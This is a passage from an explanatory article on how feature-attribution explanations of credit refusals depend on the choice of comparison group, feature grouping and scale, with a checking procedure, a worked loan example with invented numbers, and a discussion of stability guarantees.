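| Article 86 | The decision and the system's role in it, with no comparison named | "Main elements", left undefined | Open | Not stated in the article |
| Dun & Bradstreet Austria | How the agency used the person's data, perhaps compared with other data | Less than a formula or every step | Open | Letting the person contest the decision |
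| Regulation B | The refusal, with a choice of comparison groups | Factors the lender considered or scored | Open | Giving the applicant specific reasons |

BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That requirement would set the explanation's purpose, but the lender would still have to choose the comparison and decide how to report factors that act together.

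### One refusal, two leading reasons

Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation shows how much an explanation can depend on the comparison group. They trained a model on artificial credit records and refused the riskiest 20% of applicants. They then compared each refused applicant in a sample with two sets of 50 people who had only just passed, one chosen at random and the other made up of those the model treated as most similar to the refused applicant. For each comparison, they divided the gap in the log-odds of default among six parts of the credit record.

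The leading reason changed for 32% of the refused applicants. Errors in the model had a much smaller effect. When the researchers kept the random comparison group but replaced the model with the true formula behind the simulated defaults, the leading reason changed for about 7%.

The following figures are for one applicant. Positive numbers count against her:

| Part of the record | Random just-passing group | Similar just-passing group |
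|---|---|---|
| Late payments | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Credit cards and similar credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Age of credit file | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Recent applications for credit | −0.18 | +0.02 |
| Instalment loans | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Public records | −0.13 | 0.00 |

She was using 53% of her credit limit, the same as the random group's average, so her card use couldn't explain much of the gap. Everyone in the similar group had paid late, as she had, but used only 27% of their limits on average. Both groups consist of people just over the cutoff, so both seem to fit the first comparison in the official commentary. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was unusually large.

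The +0.40 for the age of her credit file is also odd, because her oldest account is more than 24 years old. It comes from the reversal that Sudjianto and Burakov built into their records, which makes a long history count against someone who uses as much of her credit as she does. A notice that listed "length of credit history" as a reason would describe the comparison accurately but would probably confuse her.

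Even when credit cards rank first, the lender still has to decide which of balance, limit and utilization to name, because the three are counted as one feature with a single share.

The scale also affects the reasons. Stretching or shifting the log-odds scale multiplies every share by the same number, so the leading reason stays the same if the comparison group does. But Sudjianto and Burakov define "just passing" as within 0.3 log-odds of the cut-off, so recalibrating the model can change who is in the comparison group. Switching to probabilities can change the ranking of reasons directly, as it did in Kumar and Chandran's simulations.

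When several settings look legitimate, an interested party can pick one that hides a factor. Martens and colleagues warn that the party could still claim to be technically correct. It helps to fix the settings before seeing any results. Patel did this in the experiment on binned ages, using a configuration file that also fixed the measures and thresholds.

### A procedure

The following checks are for someone who can run the model, such as a reviewer at a bank or an outside examiner with access.

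1. **State the end-task.** Write down what the reader will do with the explanation.
2. **Write the full question.** Name the score and the alternative to compare it with.
3. **Fix the reference and the features.** Record who is in the comparison group, how the features are divided and what replaces an absent one.
4. **Measure the noise floor.** Rerun the explanation with new random seeds and see how often the statements the reader will see would change.
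5. **Vary one choice at a time.** If several choices change together, nobody can tell which of them moved the result.
6. **Test for interactions.** Change the leading features separately and together.
7. **Query the model.** Turn each conclusion into a prediction about the model's output, and run the model to check it.
8. **Report what survived.** Include the settings and any conclusions that failed.

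### A worked case with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A bank scores applications with the formula

$$\text{score} = \text{income} - 2 \times \text{card debt} - 8jl$$

where income and debt are in thousands of pounds, $j$ is 1 if the applicant has been in her job for less than a year, and $l$ is 1 if she wants more than £10,000. Each is 0 otherwise. The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 20. An applicant earns £32,000, owes £5,000 on her cards, started her job three months ago and wants £12,000. She scores $32 - 10 - 8 = 14$, so the bank refuses her.

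A reviewer who can run the model but can't see the formula has to check the letter to the applicant. The letter should help her get a loan like this one (step 1), so he asks why she scored 14 points when accepted applicants scored more (step 2). He uses last year's accepted applicants as his reference and considers four features: income, card debt, new job and large loan. When a feature is absent, he fills in the value from a reference applicant (step 3).

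The accepted applicants earned £34,000 and owed £2,000 on average. Half had neither a new job nor a large loan, 30% had only a large loan, 20% had only a new job, and none had both. Their average score was 30. The Shapley values therefore have to add up to −16:

| Feature | Compared with accepted applicants | Compared with all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Card debt | −6.0 | −4.4 |
| New job | −4.4 | −3.2 |
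| Large loan | −3.6 | −4.0 |
| Income | −2.0 | +2.0 |
| Total | −16.0 | −9.6 |

The reviewer drafts two claims from the first column. Debt accounts for 6 points, exactly the number of points she was short, so he writes that she would have got the loan if she had owed £2,000, like the average accepted applicant. He also writes that her new job counted against her more than the size of the loan did.

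His software uses only a random 100 of the accepted applicants. With samples of that size, the shares for debt, job and loan typically move by about 0.3 from run to run, and income's share by about 1. These figures assume standard deviations of £10,000 for the accepted applicants' incomes and £1,500 for their debts. In about 7% of runs, the size of the loan ranks above the new job. With 2,500 applicants, the noise falls to a fifth of that level and the order almost never changes (step 4). The second claim seems well supported so far.

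Next he changes the reference to all applicants and keeps everything else the same (step 5). The large loan now ranks above the new job. The rarer condition gets the larger share, and new jobs are rarer than large loans among accepted applicants but more common among all applicants. Her income also changes from a disadvantage to an advantage. He then returns to the first reference and merges job and loan into one feature, "new job with a large loan". Its share is −8, which puts it ahead of card debt. The letter therefore shouldn't call debt "the main reason" without explaining how he divided the features.

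The interaction test explains why the ranking was so fragile (step 6). He keeps her income and debt, and runs the model four times:

| | Loan of £10,000 or less | Loan above £10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A year or more in the job | 22 | 22 |
| New job | 22 | 14 |

Neither the new job nor the large loan takes any points off her score alone, but together they take off 8. Nothing about the model makes the new job worse than the large loan. The same test with debt and job shows no interaction, because cutting the debt to £2,000 adds 6 points whether or not the job is new.

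Finally, he checks the draft claims directly (step 7). With a debt of £2,000, the model gives her 20 points and she gets the loan, but with £2,500 it gives her 19 and she doesn't. Either a year in the job or a loan of £10,000 would have given her 22 points.

The letter can keep the claim about debt in a more exact form. With £2,000 of card debt, and everything else as on her form, this model would have granted the loan. The claim that her new job counted more than the size of the loan should be dropped, although it passed the noise test. The letter can say instead that a request for £10,000 would have succeeded (step 8). That may well be the most useful sentence in the letter, and she would hardly have guessed it from a list that ranked the size of the loan third. The letter shouldn't promise that any of this will hold next year, because the bank may retrain its model.

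A bank with thousands of refusals can't work through every step for each one. In one setup that Hwang and colleagues tested, explaining 9,000 cases took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, and five runs took five times as long. At about ten seconds per explanation, rerunning a disputed case is practical, but rerunning every case would take a lot of computing time. Direct queries take much less. The reviewer needed only a handful of runs to test both claims, so a bank could do that for every letter and measure the noise floor on a sample.

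### How this compares with published checklists

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for anyone who reports feature attributions. It overlaps with the procedure as follows:

| Step | Matching items in the checklist |
|---|---|
| End-task | None |
| Full question | Model and score |
| Reference and features | Features and display, reference, meaning of "absent" |
| Noise floor | Path or sampling, approximation error and seeds |
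| Vary one choice | A stability measure, in part |
| Interactions | Only where they appear among the known failure modes |
| Query the model | A faithfulness measure, for the list as a whole |
| Report | All ten |

Unlike the procedure, the checklist also covers the axioms that the method satisfies and requires a sanity check, such as the comparison of trained and random networks that exposed heatmaps that traced edges. That check would be a sensible addition to the procedure for images.

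Sarpong and Commey illustrate the checklist with a credit-risk model that has 14 features. The example reports a reference of 1,000 rows from the training data and exact Shapley values with "no sampling error". The calculation may be exact for those rows, but another 1,000 would give slightly different shares, so the noise floor isn't zero. The example also gives a faithfulness measure but omits the stability measure that the same item requires. No item covers the end-task, so a reader can't tell whether comparing the applicant with the training data was a good choice, and it probably wasn't for somebody who wants the loan.

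Despite these gaps, the checklist is just as useful for its main purpose of letting another researcher reproduce an explanation. It would also catch many of the unstated changes of question that make two lists look contradictory. Even when two methods answer the same question, Sarpong and Commey would measure the calculation error of each before concluding that the methods really disagree.

In an earlier proposal, *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025) developed a form for judging whole systems, based on the needs of the people who ask for explanations. It records which questions a system can answer, such as "why not?" and "how could I get a different result?", and whether each answer comes with a statement of how far it generalises. Their example is a loan decision in which salary is the key factor only while other factors stay within a certain range,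 a condition that an interaction test can reveal. For systems whose explanations come from a second model, they suggest finding the real reasons by running the system on hypothetical cases, which is step 7 of the procedure. But the form has no items for references, random seeds or noise, so it works better alongside a technical checklist than in place of one.

### What a stability guarantee covers

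Some researchers would rather prove that an explanation is stable than test it case by case. Such a proof would show that changing the input by less than a certain amount can change the explanation by no more than a stated amount. Sarpong and Commey list this as an open problem, which a technique called *randomized smoothing* partly solves.

Like SmoothGrad, this technique averages the explanations of many noisy copies of the input. Suppose a feature's number in the explanation always lies between 0 and 1, and the noise in each input is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the input changes by $\delta$, the average can change by at most

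$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert \delta \rVert}{2\sigma}\right) - 1$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The bound works because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlap almost completely, so the two averages draw on nearly the same cases. In practice, a computer estimates the averages from samples, which adds some error.

In the model $\max(a, b)$, for example, the gradient for $a$ falls from 1 to 0 between the inputs $(1.01, 1)$ and $(1, 1.01)$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the averaged gradient falls only from 0.528 to 0.472, a change of 0.056, which is the limit the formula guarantees. But averaging also gives $b$ a value of 0.472 at the first input, where a tiny change in $b$ would not affect the score. The guarantee therefore applies to an explanation of what matters around the input, not at that exact point.

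Other guarantees concern the prediction. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, start with a set of features that an explanation has selected. They estimate how often the model's prediction stays the same when up to a certain number of further features, chosen at random, join the set. To get this proportion right to within $e$, with a probability of at least $1 - p$, it is enough to draw

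$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/p)}{2e^2}$$

random additions. For $e = p = 0.1$ that is 150, however large the model is.

In the invented loan case, suppose the explanation selects card debt, new job and large loan, and we replace the applicant's income with the average for accepted applicants. The score is $34 - 10 - 8 = 16$, a refusal. With her real income the score is 14, still a refusal, so the explanation passes with 100%. These three facts are enough for a refusal, but the applicant wanted to know how to get the loan, and she can't learn from the guarantee that she would have got it by asking for £2,000 less.

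Both kinds of guarantee also assume that the score, the reference and the features are fixed. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, the leading reason changed for 32% of refused applicants although their records had not changed, so checking a limit on the effect of small input changes would not have revealed this. A method could also pass any test of how much the list of reasons changes by returning the same list for every applicant.
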